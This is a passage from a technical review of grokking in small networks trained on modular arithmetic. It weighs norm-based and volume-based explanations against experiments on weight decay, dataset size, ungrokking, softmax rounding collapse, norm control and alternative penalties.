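| Halve the weight decay | Wait doubles | No direct effect | Depends on how the barrier changes |
| Halve the learning rate | Wait doubles | Wait quadruples | Wait grows exponentially |
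| Double the batch size | No effect | Wait doubles | Wait grows exponentially |
| Use the full batch | Still happens | Stops | Stops |
| Add training data | Same rate, but different start and end points | Less space to search | Depends on how the barrier changes |

Truong and colleagues' results match the slide best, since the delay was inversely proportional to both weight decay and the learning rate. The effect of dataset size is harder to explain. If the delay depends only on the logarithm of a norm ratio, doubling the delay requires squaring that ratio, so modest changes in norm cannot produce the steep increases in delay that Power and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that the pull towards the generalising circuit weakens near the critical dataset size, where both circuits need similar norms. Varma and colleagues list the steep dependence on dataset size as an unsolved puzzle.

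### What full-batch training rules out

Varma and colleagues computed every gradient from the entire training set, and their networks still grokked. Minibatch noise therefore can't be a general explanation of grokking.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, using full batches and steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow. The network eventually generalised, but it improved gradually and took an extremely long time.

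Power and colleagues found that some networks generalised with full-batch Adam and no added noise, given enough data, but that noise from small batches or random changes to the weights improved generalisation. We cannot tell from these experiments whether noise helped by moving networks into larger regions or in some other way.

Full-batch training can also be less smooth than gradient flow. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that each finite step changes the gradient at the next one, even without mini-batches. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW can overshoot and oscillate, which might move a network across a small barrier. In one full-batch run near the critical dataset size, Varma and colleagues saw test accuracy jump several times while the training loss fluctuated within a fixed range.

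Grokking under full-batch training is evidence against the idea that minibatch noise moves the network to the larger region, but it is not evidence against the claim that the region is larger. Removing the noise does not change the volume of any region under a fixed prior, and more starting points may still lead to a larger region.

### A favoured solution can stay out of reach

Training reaches the basin with the lower penalised loss or free energy only if a path to it exists and is short enough. Odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to one in favour of that basin don't determine whether reaching it takes a thousand steps or longer than anyone will train.

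Varma and colleagues trained networks on small training sets, starting some from random weights and others from a generalising solution learned on the full table. The second group ended with a lower training loss in every case. The networks that started from random weights had stopped improving at a worse solution, although a better one existed for the same data.

The starting point also affected the apparent critical dataset size. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalised settled at about the same accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 examples. If training always found the favoured solution, both would need the same amount of data.

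A network can take far longer to generalise than weight decay alone would suggest. With Varma and colleagues' usual settings, η = 0.001 and α = 1, the natural timescale of the slide is 1,000 steps. But one of their runs, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million steps, or 10,000 times that timescale, before its norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. A smooth slide cannot easily explain such a long pause. Varma and colleagues suggest that training eventually found a more efficient generalising circuit.

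*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that holding the norm high seemed to prevent grokking in some runs, but had only delayed it past the end of the training budget.

Adding noise does not always shorten the delay before a network generalises. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) analyses a search for a hidden signal in N dimensions, where nearly all possible settings are almost unrelated to the signal. Noise keeps pushing the search back towards these settings because there are far more of them. When the signal is weak, the time needed to reach the lowest-loss solution grows exponentially with N. Noise could delay grokking in the same way if memorising solutions take up more total volume than generalising ones.

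## Experiments that vary the amount of data and the strength of weight decay

According to the norm account, the number of training examples determines which circuit the network ends up using, and the strength of weight decay affects only how quickly this happens. Varma and colleagues tested both claims on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers with 512 hidden neurons trained with AdamW on full batches. They set weight decay to 1 by default but varied it in several tests.

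### How much norm each circuit needs

In an ordinary network, both circuits contribute to the same logits, so it is hard to measure the efficiency of either. Varma and colleagues therefore trained networks that contained only one of them. For memorising, they gave every training pair a random answer, so that there was no rule to learn, and attributed the network's entire norm to memorising. For generalising, they trained on large parts of the real addition table and kept only the networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. To check this, they collected a network's logits for all 113³ combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer into one vector, and required the cosine waves that the algorithm produces to account for more than 95% of that vector's norm.

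The experiments covered memorising and generalising networks trained with many dataset sizes, decay strengths and random starting weights. The networks were sorted into six groups by the size of the correct logit. At a given logit size, memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while generalising networks needed the same norm regardless of the size of the training set. The theory predicts a critical dataset size only if both trends hold.

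Random answers may make memorising look less efficient than it is with real sums, where a network can store 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 as one fact. Varma and colleagues note that some memorising networks give the same answer to both. Storing such pairs together makes little difference near the critical size. If the training set contains 1,500 of the 12,769 sums, only about 12% of them also appear in reverse order, so the network would have about 6% fewer facts to store. With the full table, it would have almost half as many.

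Variation between seeds is a bigger complication. On a plot of all the generalising networks, a larger norm doesn't seem to produce larger logits. The expected relationship appears only among networks with the same seed and dataset size that differ in weight decay. Memorising networks varied even more in norm, and the most efficient of them were more efficient than the generalising ones. The theory requires memorisation to be more efficient on small training sets, because otherwise there would be no crossing point. The wide spread also helps explain why the critical size varies between seeds.

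The norm can also fall without transfer from one circuit to the other. In a grokking run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the correct logits of both circuits rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. They suggest training was removing weights that neither circuit needed.

The volume account makes no direct prediction about these norms. But under a Gaussian measure, a solution that needs a larger norm tends to have less volume, so the measurements are compatible with both accounts. They also don't show that the difference in norm causes a network to switch algorithms.

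### Retraining a grokked network on fewer examples

Suppose a network has already grokked and the experimenter removes most of its training examples. The network still answers the remaining ones correctly, but on the norm account it should switch from the trigonometric circuit to a stored table, because the table needs less norm when there are few examples to store. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal and called it ungrokking.

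The networks were trained on the full addition table and then on only a subset of it. Their accuracy on the removed sums was measured once it had settled. One sweep used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten seeds for each. On the smallest subsets, the networks ended up getting most of the removed sums wrong, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On subsets of intermediate size, some networks settled at middling accuracy on the removed sums.

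The researchers repeated the test with different decay strengths, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided. Each curve dropped sharply from high accuracy to nearly zero at about the same subset size. They also tried nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the rearrangement of objects, retraining each network for 100,000 steps. Accuracy again often fell to nearly zero, and on most of the tasks it dropped at the same subset size for every decay strength.

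Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is more surprising because the network receives no new examples. In his AXRP interview (2024), Varma argued that ungrokking counts against the idea that grokking is only a wait for the right internal representation, since a grokked network already has it. He also said that the theory does not predict the dataset size at which the drop occurs. He recalled that ungrokking took longer with weaker weight decay, as the norm account implies, but the paper does not include that result.

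A network can also stop generalising even if its training data do not change. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports this happening after about ten million training steps without weight decay. The theory of circuit efficiency does not predict this loss of generalisation, because neither the data nor the efficiency of the circuits has changed.

### Can training without noise test the volume account?

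The volume account can also predict that memorising becomes favoured when there are fewer examples. But a network that still fits all its remaining examples needs something to push it out of the generalising region. Random noise could do this, given enough time. Varma and colleagues used full batches, so their networks had no sampling noise, and weight decay is the most likely cause of the change. Ungrokking is therefore strong evidence for the mechanism in the norm account. However, AdamW can overshoot and oscillate even with full batches, so the evidence would be stronger if the same test without weight decay left the networks unchanged.

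Weight decay's very small effect on the critical size is less decisive evidence. The norm account had predicted this result, whereas the combined free energy usually gives a critical size that depends on weight decay. In the earlier example, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 more than doubled the critical size. But that calculation assumed a temperature of 1, the noise level of the ordinary posterior.

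| Temperature | Critical size at α = 0.001 | Critical size at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 577 | 1,227 |
| 0.1 | 1,118 | 1,470 |
| 0.01 | 1,455 | 1,497 |
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

With little noise, the volume term almost vanishes and the critical dataset size hardly depends on weight decay, even if the generalising region is much larger. The overlapping curves are evidence against a learner that samples from the ordinary posterior and is influenced about equally by norm and volume, but full-batch training was already unlikely to behave that way.

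Noiseless training can still test whether larger regions attract more starting points, but the ungrokking runs can't test this because they all start from a generalising solution. A better test of volume would repeat the ungrokking experiment with controlled amounts of noise. If volume matters, the critical dataset size should change as the noise increases and should also begin to depend on weight decay.

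### Partial generalisation near the critical size

When the two circuits are almost equally efficient, the theory allows the network to end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both, which would give middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call a late rise to middling accuracy semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs from random starting weights, with ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size because networks take far longer to generalise as the dataset shrinks.

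At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking. In one example, test accuracy reached 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. The six networks may therefore have been still changing rather than stable mixtures.

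The retrained networks give better evidence of mixtures of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues split each network's correct logit into a trigonometric part and a remainder, which they attributed to memorising. As the subset grew, the ratio of the trigonometric part to the remainder rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. This fits the version of their theorem in which both circuits survive and the more efficient one is stronger.

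We can use this range to roughly estimate κ, which describes how quickly logits grow with the weights. If the squared norm needed for memorising is proportional to the number of examples, going from 390 to 1,494 examples roughly doubles the norm. In the theorem, the ratio of strengths is the ratio of norms raised to the power 2κ/(2 − κ). Doubling the norm changes the ratio of strengths a millionfold if that power is about 20, which makes κ about 1.8. A 10% difference in norm would then make one circuit nearly seven times as strong as the other, so an even balance would be rare.

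The measure behind this estimate is imperfect. Both circuits raise the correct logit on training examples, so the trigonometric part can include some of the memorising circuit's output. Varma and colleagues think their measure overstates the generalising circuit and understates the memorising one. In semi-grokking runs, it assigned the memorising circuit large negative logits for correct training answers.

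*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports a replication with 2,000 to 4,000 training examples and 11 seeds per setting. Transformers with a hidden size of 64 had middling accuracy between 2,000 and 3,000 examples and were nearly perfect at 3,000. The range of dataset sizes that gave middling accuracy was about 1,000 examples wide for every model size tested. These figures are averages over seeds, so an average of 50% could mean that every network had about 50% accuracy, or that half the networks had generalised and the others had not.

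Semi-grokking gives little reason to prefer one account over the other. Neither requires it, and the volume account could treat mixed networks as a separate region of parameter space.

### Where generalisation begins

The apparent critical dataset size depends heavily on the weights training starts from. As described earlier, networks trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked needed only 800 to 1,000. If networks tend to get stuck in the kind of solution they already have, the dataset size at which the circuits are equally efficient is probably between these figures. The grokked networks' lower training loss suggests that it is closer to the lower figure.

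More data also sped up generalisation in a later paper, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). Small transformers trained on close to the critical amount of data took about 3,500 steps to generalise on modular addition. With more data, they took about 500, while the time they needed to memorise hardly changed. Both accounts predict a switch at some dataset size, so this result doesn't favour either.

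The length of training also affects where the boundary appears. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trained 16 networks on 25% of the data and another 16 on 30%, for up to 40,000 epochs. None grokked with 25%, and 11 grokked with 30%, all after epoch 28,800. Some of the other five might have grokked with a little more training.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained 6,500 networks on modular addition, using 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, ten training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination. They measured how strongly the variation in a network's hidden activity was concentrated in its five main directions. The change from spread-out to concentrated activity was sharper for larger moduli. For all the moduli, it happened when around 39% of the addition table was used for training, or 42% in a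 follow-up with moduli up to 397.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Where generalisation begins | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, retraining | Grokked network | 6–8% of the table | Until accuracy settled |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | Random | About 16% | Up to tens of millions of epochs |
| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* | Random | Between 25% and 30% | 40,000 epochs |
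| Bi and colleagues | Random | 39–42% | 40,000 steps, or about 4,100 epochs at modulus 113 |

The networks and measures differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. But the boundary is higher where training was shorter, as we would expect if many of the networks would have grokked with more training. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for example, grokked when trained on 30% of the possible examples.

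A constant fraction would be surprising on either account. It would mean the number of examples needed grows with the square of the modulus, from about 1,100 at modulus 53 to about 24,600 at modulus 251. The trigonometric circuit stores one position on each circle for every number, so one might expect its norm and its number of constrained weights to grow more slowly, and the fraction needed to fall as the modulus rises. The fixed limit of 40,000 steps may have hidden such a trend, because it allowed about 18,700 passes through the smaller of these training sets but only about 830 through the larger.

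### Why the number of examples is not enough

Two training sets of the same size can also contain different amounts of information. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on half of the addition table for modulus 97. The networks grokked when the half was chosen at random. When each sum and its mirror image, such as 10 + 3 and 3 + 10, were always in the same half, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repeats, even though the architecture, optimiser and number of training examples were unchanged. Grokking gradually returned as Tian and colleagues reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

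The symmetric half contains about 2,380 distinct sums, counting each mirrored pair once, compared with about 3,540 in a random half. A memorising circuit that stores each pair as one fact therefore has a third less to store, which makes it more competitive on both accounts. The random split also makes the test easier, because about half of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training set. The networks trained on the symmetric half might still have grokked eventually, since a random training set with as few distinct sums would cover only about 29% of the table, and generalisation can be very slow with so little data.

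Tian and colleagues explain the effect of data in terms of low-loss regions. Any weight setting that fits a large training set also fits every smaller set inside it, so adding examples can only shrink the region that fits the training data. The part of that region that fits the whole table stays the same, so the generalising share of the volume cannot fall. This argument is exact if the network must answer every example correctly, but only approximate for average loss, because low loss on some examples can compensate for high loss on others.

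To test this, Tian and colleagues trained networks to compute powers modulo 1997, with inputs from ranges of 97 to 1,997 numbers. For each range, they tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the range grew, training and validation accuracy rose together in more of the combinations, and fewer ended in pure memorisation, until none did. This trend fits the volume argument, but the norm account also predicts it. Tian and colleagues describe the test as an indirect probe of volume, not a measurement.

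### Sweeps over the strength of weight decay

Truong and colleagues trained ten networks at each of eight decay strengths on arithmetic modulo 97.

| Decay strength | Networks that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
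| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Other sweeps show a similar pattern. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), which covers 210 runs, almost no networks grokked at weight decay strengths below about 0.016, and 90 to 100% did between 0.1 and 2. Within that range, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a strength of 10, all the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different inputs, collapsed to the same pattern. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on several tasks at once. With two tasks, they took about 98,000 steps to grok at a strength of 0.1 and roughly 28,000 to 45,000 at 0.2 to 0.3.

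Pearce and colleagues found the same sequence in more than a thousand small networks trained on strings of 1s and 0s, although they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than the sum of their squares. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With still more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing.

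The networks trained with weak weight decay may have failed to grok only because training was too short. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, Truong and colleagues' networks would need about 127,000 steps at a strength of 0.01 and more than a million at 0.001. At 0.01, the squared norm had fallen only from 14,686 to 11,877, compared with 1,942 after grokking at 0.1, so the weights were probably still shrinking. At 0.001, the squared norm had risen slightly, from 14,808 to 15,060, so the weights had not started to shrink.

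*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* maps this boundary in more detail, using 1,890 transformers trained on addition modulo 23 with full-batch gradient descent, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 decay strengths. It fits the boundary between memorising and grokking with a curve on which the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay α is constant. A fixed training time would produce such a curve if the delay before grokking is proportional to 1/(ηα), as in the slow slide that Boursier and colleagues describe. A boundary of this kind reflects how long the switch takes and doesn't show which solution is favoured.

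Very strong weight decay can prevent a network from keeping any useful circuit. The theory of circuit efficiency compares circuits that both fit the training data, so the runs that failed at high strengths don't test whether the critical dataset size depends on weight decay.

Testing that requires varying the amount of data and the strength of weight decay together. Bi and colleagues did so at modulus 113 and found that the boundary of the grokking region shifted with weight decay. This may be compatible with the ungrokking result, despite the apparent conflict, because their networks started from random weights and trained for at most 40,000 steps. Stronger weight decay makes networks grok sooner, so more of them will grok within that limit even if the critical size is the same.

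Longer runs could show whether the shift is only an effect of the time limit. If it is, the shift should disappear once the networks have settled. If the free energy is responsible, the shift should remain, at least in training with enough noise. The direction of the shift could also help distinguish the two explanations. Under a time limit, stronger weight decay should let networks grok with fewer examples, as long as it isn't strong enough to prevent learning. In the free-energy example, stronger weight decay raises the critical size, although different norms and volumes could reverse that.

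## Experiments that remove weight decay or control the norm

Varma and colleagues' networks switched circuits with weight decay on. Other experiments remove weight decay, hold the norm fixed or penalise something else. They test three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Networks need weight decay to grok.
- A network's total norm has to fall as it starts to generalise.
- A generalising network gets larger logits than a memorising one from the same norm.

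The norm account depends on the claim about logits. It could still be true without the other two claims if something besides weight decay favours efficient circuits. A network can become more efficient while its total norm rises, if its logits rise enough.

### Early results

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) tied generalisation to a narrow range of weight norms, the "Goldilocks zone". As Varma and colleagues summarise the argument, a network with very large starting weights memorises quickly, but regularisation then takes a long time to bring its norm down to that range. Large starting weights produced grokking even on tasks such as reading handwritten digits. Varma and colleagues accept that large starting weights can slow generalisation, but expect grokking to have a different cause in modular arithmetic, where networks grok from ordinary starting weights.

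Two other early papers reported grokking without weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained networks with Adam and saw the loss stay near zero for long periods, then spike. The norm of the last layer grew rapidly before the spikes, and test accuracy often jumped when they occurred. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) found grokking in shallow networks trained with squared error, which compares each output with a fixed target. They attributed it to a shift from "lazy" training, in which a network fits the data while its internal features barely change, to "rich" training, in which it learns new features.

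It was unclear how far the result with squared error applied to other networks. With cross-entropy, a network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, but with squared error it cannot, because an output that overshoots its target raises the loss. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, tried multiplying the outputs by different constants, as Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues had done. This changed the delay before generalisation in shallow networks that generalised anyway. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, no constant they tried produced grokking without regularisation.

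### Rounding errors that stop learning

Prieto and colleagues traced many of these failures to rounding. Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax computes the probability of the correct answer by dividing the exponential of that answer's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Once the correct logit exceeds the log of the sum of the other exponentials by about 16.6, those exponentials are too small to change the total. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct logit receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

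"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports experiments on networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, meaning that rounding errors in the softmax made the gradient to the correct logits zero. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers made it stop later. With 40% of the addition table used for training, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. Blocking the gradient to the correct logits from epoch 6,000 also stopped learning in a network that was generalising, which is evidence that the missing gradient was responsible.

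Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that changes much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, and their norm rose substantially. This is direct evidence against the claims that grokking needs weight decay and that the norm must fall.

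Rounding may also explain part of *Omnigrok*'s results. Prieto and colleagues repeated its handwritten digits experiment with cross-entropy, 200 training images and starting weights 100 times the usual size. Nearly all the training examples were in softmax collapse from the start. Weight decay reduced the norm, which eased the collapse, and test accuracy rose. A smaller norm may have helped here simply because it restored the gradient.

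StableMax changes the loss as well as removing the rounding error. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) isolated the effect of rounding by keeping the usual loss but rearranging the calculation so that rounding no longer erased the gradient. Without weight decay, small networks learning a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250, when the gap between the correct logit and the others reached 16.6. The loss then spiked and test accuracy dropped to 23% under the standard calculation, while test accuracy kept rising to 85% under the corrected one.

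With the corrected calculation and a weight decay of 0.2, networks reached 100% on the same task. Weight decay may therefore do more than prevent rounding errors, but the comparison is not exact because Barron and colleagues used a different Adam setting in that experiment.

Softmax collapse is also a poor explanation of Varma and colleagues' main results. They had already used 64-bit numbers to reduce the problem, according to Barron and colleagues. Rounding also gives no reason to expect a network to go back to memorising when it loses most of its training examples.

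### Where the slingshots come from

The same rounding error produces the spikes that Thilak and colleagues saw. During softmax collapse, the gradients are so small that Adam's running measure of their size shrinks towards zero. When an example's correct logit falls back below the threshold, that example's gradient returns. Adam divides this gradient by the tiny running measure and takes a huge step. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking or Glitching?* that the step at a spike was typically about 50 times larger than the one before. Computing only the loss with 64-bit numbers removed the spikes.

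Liu and colleagues also showed how rounding can inflate the norm. Normally the gradients of all the logits sum to zero, so they leave the average of the last layer's weight vectors unchanged. During softmax collapse, the wrong logits still receive small gradients but the correct one does not, so the average starts to drift. This drift pushes the average of the features entering that layer in the opposite direction. The two averages then make each other grow, exponentially under the theory's assumptions.

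This extra norm does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it lowers every logit by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues saw even the correct logits become strongly negative. Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by the correct logit. That measure would be useless in such a network, but the margin between the correct logit and the others would still work.

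The effect of the spikes on generalisation depends on the set-up. Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy jumped at each spike on modular division, whereas Barron and colleagues found that a spike in a run without weight decay erased much of what the network had learned. In their experiments with weight decay on addition modulo 31, spikes only slowed and weakened grokking. Test accuracy averaged 94% with the standard calculation and 100% with the corrected one.

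### What AdamW does when gradients are tiny

The norm account uses a squared-norm penalty, but most grokking experiments use AdamW, which in general does not minimise one. Barron and colleagues' analysis narrows this gap for the end of training. AdamW includes a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to avoid division by zero. When the weights have stopped changing, the gradient g of each weight w satisfies

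g/(|g| + ε) + λw = 0,

where λ is the decay strength. If the gradient is much smaller than ε, this becomes g ≈ −ελw. That is also the condition for a minimum of the loss plus (ελ/2)||w||². AdamW then behaves like ordinary weight decay with α = ελ, at least for weights well below the limit of 1/λ that Xie and Li derived. With λ = 1, the equivalent α is only 10⁻⁸.

Barron and colleagues predicted that the gap between the correct logit and the others would level off near ln(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε, and measured 17.9. The gradients shrink exponentially as this gap grows, so a tenfold increase in λ should lower the gap by only about ln 10, or 2.3, if the weights change little. That may be one reason the critical dataset size barely changed when Varma and colleagues varied weight decay, even though weight decay affects the size of the logits.

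### When the norm rises

A rising norm under StableMax is not very surprising, because StableMax needs much larger logits than softmax to reach the same low loss. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, the correct answer has logit x and every wrong answer has logit −x.

| Probability of the correct answer | x under softmax | x under StableMax |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.7 | 104 |
| 99.99% | 7.0 | 1,057 |

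Raising the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 99.99% takes logits about 1.5 times larger under softmax and ten times larger under StableMax. If logits grow as the cube of the weights, the norm must rise by 14% under softmax and more than double under StableMax. A network trained with StableMax could therefore become somewhat more efficient and still need a larger norm to keep lowering its loss. Barron and colleagues found that, even with weight decay, StableMax networks ended with a gap of about 3,200 between the correct logit and the others.

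*When Data Falls Short* also used StableMax, but its norms rose during knowledge distillation, in which student networks learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked. The teacher had learned addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the students learned the same operation modulo 107. With 30% of the table and no teacher, networks trained with weight decay grokked, but those without it did not within 15,000 steps. With a teacher, both groups generalised quickly, and the norm of the students without weight decay rose throughout.

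These runs show that a network can generalise while its norm rises. They are weaker evidence about why a network stops memorising without a teacher, because the teacher's outputs carried information from a solution it had already learned. A teacher may also make memorising harder, since the student has to match a set of probabilities for each example as well as the right answer.

The paper's title describes the students as grokking "below the critical threshold", which the paper puts at about 25% of the table. Below this threshold, its networks without a teacher failed to grok within the training budget, but the two circuits are not necessarily equally efficient at that point. Students generalised with 20% of the table, or about 2,290 sums, while networks without a teacher failed to do so in 30,000 steps. But some of Varma and colleagues' networks eventually generalised without a teacher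 on fewer sums, between 1,500 and 2,050, modulo 113. The generalising circuit may therefore already have been the more efficient one with 2,290 sums, and the teacher may have helped the student reach it sooner.

### Holding the norm fixed

Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, so a step of the same length changes their direction more. This side effect could explain the link between weight decay and grokking. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call the relevant quantity the effective learning rate. In a network whose outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights, it is η/||w|| for Adam and η/||w||² for plain gradient descent, where η is the learning rate.

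To separate the effect of the norm from that of the effective learning rate, Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the norm change in one group and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other. Almost all the networks memorised within about 1,000 steps. The rescaled networks then generalised quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Among the networks whose norm could change, the learning rate mattered more than weight decay. They conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm itself, is responsible for grokking.

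The experiment shows that the total norm does not have to fall, but it does not really remove weight decay. If a step raises the norm by 0.1%, rescaling shrinks every weight by about 0.1%, just as weight decay of the right strength would. A more efficient circuit also keeps its advantage at a fixed norm, because its larger logits give it a lower loss.

When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network to a standard size, the networks with fixed weight norms no longer generalised. The normalised inputs made the attention patterns too sharp to train easily, and the networks could no longer soften them by shrinking the relevant weights. Grokking returned when they applied weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. Some weights therefore had to shrink in this architecture, even though the total norm of the others stayed the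 same.

Lyle and colleagues could also control when these networks grokked. They kept the learning rate low for up to several hundred thousand steps, then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 substantially changed the internal features and led to grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not. This is good evidence that the effective learning rate controls when a network leaves the memorising solution. It doesn't explain why the network ends up at a generalising solution instead of another memorising one. Lyle and colleagues note that changing the features is not enough, because a network can move from one poor solution to another.

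Prieto and colleagues prevented scaling in a different way. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (w·g/||w||²)w.

Each step of plain gradient descent is then perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new squared norm is ||w||² + η²||g⊥||², so the norm cannot fall. A transformer trained this way without weight decay still reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, with no long period of memorisation first.

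This is the clearest evidence that generalisation does not require a falling norm. It also fits the claim that generalising networks are more efficient. With small steps, ⊥Grad keeps the norm almost constant, so if an already low loss falls much further in a homogeneous network, the normalised margin must have grown, and that growth must account for most of the fall.

### Did anyone measure efficiency?

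To compare the efficiency of circuits fairly, researchers can use the normalised margin or, as Varma and colleagues did, compare the norms of networks with similar logits. Dividing the logits by the norm is not enough, because scaling up all the weights of a network with several layers raises that ratio without changing the circuit.

| Experiment | Weight decay | Total norm | Compared logits with norm? |
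|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, networks with one circuit | On | Depended on circuit and data | Yes |
| Prieto and colleagues, StableMax | Off | Rose | No |
| *When Data Falls Short*, students | Off | Rose | No |
| Lyle and colleagues, rescaled networks | Varied | Roughly constant | No |
| Barron and colleagues, corrected loss | Off | Not reported | No, only logits |

The one experiment here that compared the two therefore used weight decay. The others do not show whether networks that grok without weight decay become more efficient as they do so.

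Weak evidence suggests that they do. Prieto and colleagues found that a network that had grokked with StableMax used only a few frequencies in its output layer, like the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues described. They call this result superficial. But if the circuit is the same, Varma and colleagues' measurements suggest that it would need less norm than memorising 40% of the table (about 5,100 sums).

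### Could implicit regularisation save the norm account?

Varma and colleagues argue that grokking can happen without weight decay because training has its own implicit bias towards the generalising circuit, which adds to the effect of weight decay. If so, weaker weight decay would slow grokking but not eliminate it.

The suggestion is reasonable, but it would fit any case of generalisation if "implicit regularisation" means whatever makes a network generalise. To test it, we would need to measure efficiency separately from generalisation. The most direct evidence against it would be a network that groks without weight decay while its normalised margin stays the same or falls. Checking this requires only copies of the network saved before and after the transition.

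If weight decay and the implicit effect add up, the delay should stop growing once weight decay is much weaker than the implicit effect. Truong and colleagues instead found that the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay, so any implicit effect was probably small over the range they tested.

Retraining grokked networks without weight decay would be more revealing. If they are still biased towards efficient circuits, that bias should favour memorising when there are very few examples, so they should eventually ungrok. If networks without weight decay grok readily on large training sets but never ungrok on tiny ones, even after much longer training, their bias would seem to favour generalising solutions for some reason other than efficiency.

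Existing theory covers only some of the relevant experiments. Lyu and Li's proof that gradient descent increases the normalised margin applies only to losses that fall exponentially as the margin grows, which includes cross-entropy but not StableMax. Plain gradient descent is also extremely slow under cross-entropy, and Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok without weight decay. Adam avoids much of this slowdown by enlarging its steps as the gradients shrink, but the proof does not cover Adam.

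### Penalising something other than the squared norm

If weight decay works by selecting the solution with the smallest penalty, other penalties should cause grokking too. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) tested two others on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table for training. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions with many zero weights. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Penalising this norm favours matrices that use few directions. Networks grokked with either penalty. Under the L1 penalty, their Euclidean norm rose even as they generalised.

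Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training first fits the data and then takes about 1/(ηβ) further steps to reduce the penalty, where β is the penalty's strength. The timescale is the same for weight decay. Reducing the penalty improves test accuracy only if a small penalty is associated with generalisation.

The choice of penalty can affect which solution a model learns. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and one training example requires 2a + b = 2. Weight decay favors the solution with the smallest sum of squares, a = 0.8, b = 0.4, while an L1 penalty favors the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, a = 1, b = 0. If the true rule is a = 1, b = 0, only minimizing the L1 penalty recovers it.

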